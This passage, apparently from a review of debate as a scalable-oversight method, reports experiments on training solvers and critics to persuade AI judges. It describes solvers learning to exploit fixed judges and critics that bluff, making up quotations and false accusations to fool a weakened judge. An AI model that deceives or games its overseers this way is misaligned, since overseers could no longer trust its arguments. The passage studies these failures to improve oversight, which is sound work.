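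The more worrying limitation is that honest persuasion seems hard to learn. In two further experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the correct answers. When they rewarded it for saying whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

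### Whether the critic needs training

Irving and colleagues proposed training both sides of the debate. Training only the solver, with an ordinary model as its critic, would take much less compute, but the evidence on whether this would work is mixed.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the question in 2026 without training any models. For each problem, they had a model write 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and, in some experiments, 20 replies to each criticism. Selecting the solution the judge likes best out of ten or twenty imitates the effect of training a solver to please that judge, and selecting the most damaging criticism imitates the effect of training the critic. The method is cheap compared with training, though it still took more than 50,000 model calls and about $500 per problem.

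Selecting solutions that the judge liked lowered accuracy on programming problems, as it did in the runs by Kenton and colleagues without a critic, but raised it by about 20 percentage points on ARC-AGI puzzles. Adding a critic reduced the harm on programming problems and on formal proofs in Lean. But choosing the most damaging criticism instead of a typical one made almost no difference to the solver's accuracy on any of the three tasks.

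Part of the benefit could have come from the extra text rather than the disagreement. To test this, the researchers gave the solver a larger thinking budget, equal to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs.

Arcadia Alignment call their result on training the critic inconclusive. They used only 28 problems, too few to detect small effects. An untrained critic might also have been good enough because the solver hadn't yet learned to beat it. Their critics also couldn't think privately before speaking, so they often announced and withdrew several flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had little reason to believe them.

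When Kenton and colleagues actually trained models, they reached the opposite conclusion. In preliminary experiments, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver gave results no better than having no critic. The two findings may be compatible. Choosing from twenty attempts gives a solver almost no opportunity to discover what a particular critic misses, whereas a solver that faces the same critic throughout a long training run may learn to exploit it, just as it exploits a fixed judge. If so, selection among a few samples would underestimate the value of a critic that keeps learning, and only longer training runs could show by how much.

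Earlier training experiments don't settle this, because they measured the judge's accuracy and assigned each debater an answer to defend. In 2023, a project at Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, but the project was also training the judge. When the debaters improved and the judge stayed the same, the judge's accuracy didn't clearly change.

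Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, got a clearer result on a similar task, using a judge that stayed fixed while the debaters trained. They first adjusted the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to imitate human verdicts, partly because the original agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. When they trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not produce a similar improvement.

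Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge speeches from two consultants who defended opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of debate's advantage in their experiment came from the judge hearing both sides, and relatively little from either side refuting the other. But the judge's accuracy still rose only with better debaters, not with more persuasive consultants. Training against an opponent may teach a debater to make arguments that can withstand a reply, even when the reply itself does little to help the judge.

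### When a rebuttal helps

Rebuttals seem to matter in some experiments and not in others. When Elasky and colleagues removed them from finished debates, the judge almost always gave the same verdict. Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in letting the solver answer the critic when they trained with their usual judge. But a rebuttal helped considerably when they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The judge stayed reliable for longer, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and no rebuttal.

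The difference probably comes from what the judge can check without help. When the critic made a false accusation, the usual judge could redo the algebra, so it didn't need the solver's defense. The weakened judge couldn't, and its critic exploited this by making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Only the solver was in a position to point this out. The critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues had no incentive to bluff, so rebuttals had even less to correct.

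So the results don't really conflict, and they suggest that a rebuttal is most useful when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't tell. But the solver's replies were not good examples of honest argument. They accused the critic of misconduct, and they too used capital letters. In one debate, the critic asked the judge to look very carefully at a derivative, without saying what was wrong with it. The solver replied that the derivative was "standard and correct". The derivative was correct, and so was the judge's ruling, but a solver with a wrong derivative could have given the same reply.

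Arcadia Alignment found both outcomes with judges that had to give one-word verdicts without any reasoning. Allowing a rebuttal made the selected solutions more accurate on programming problems and puzzles. On the Lean proofs, it raised the solver's chance of winning but lowered its accuracy, as one would expect if the solver were persuading the judge to drop correct objections.
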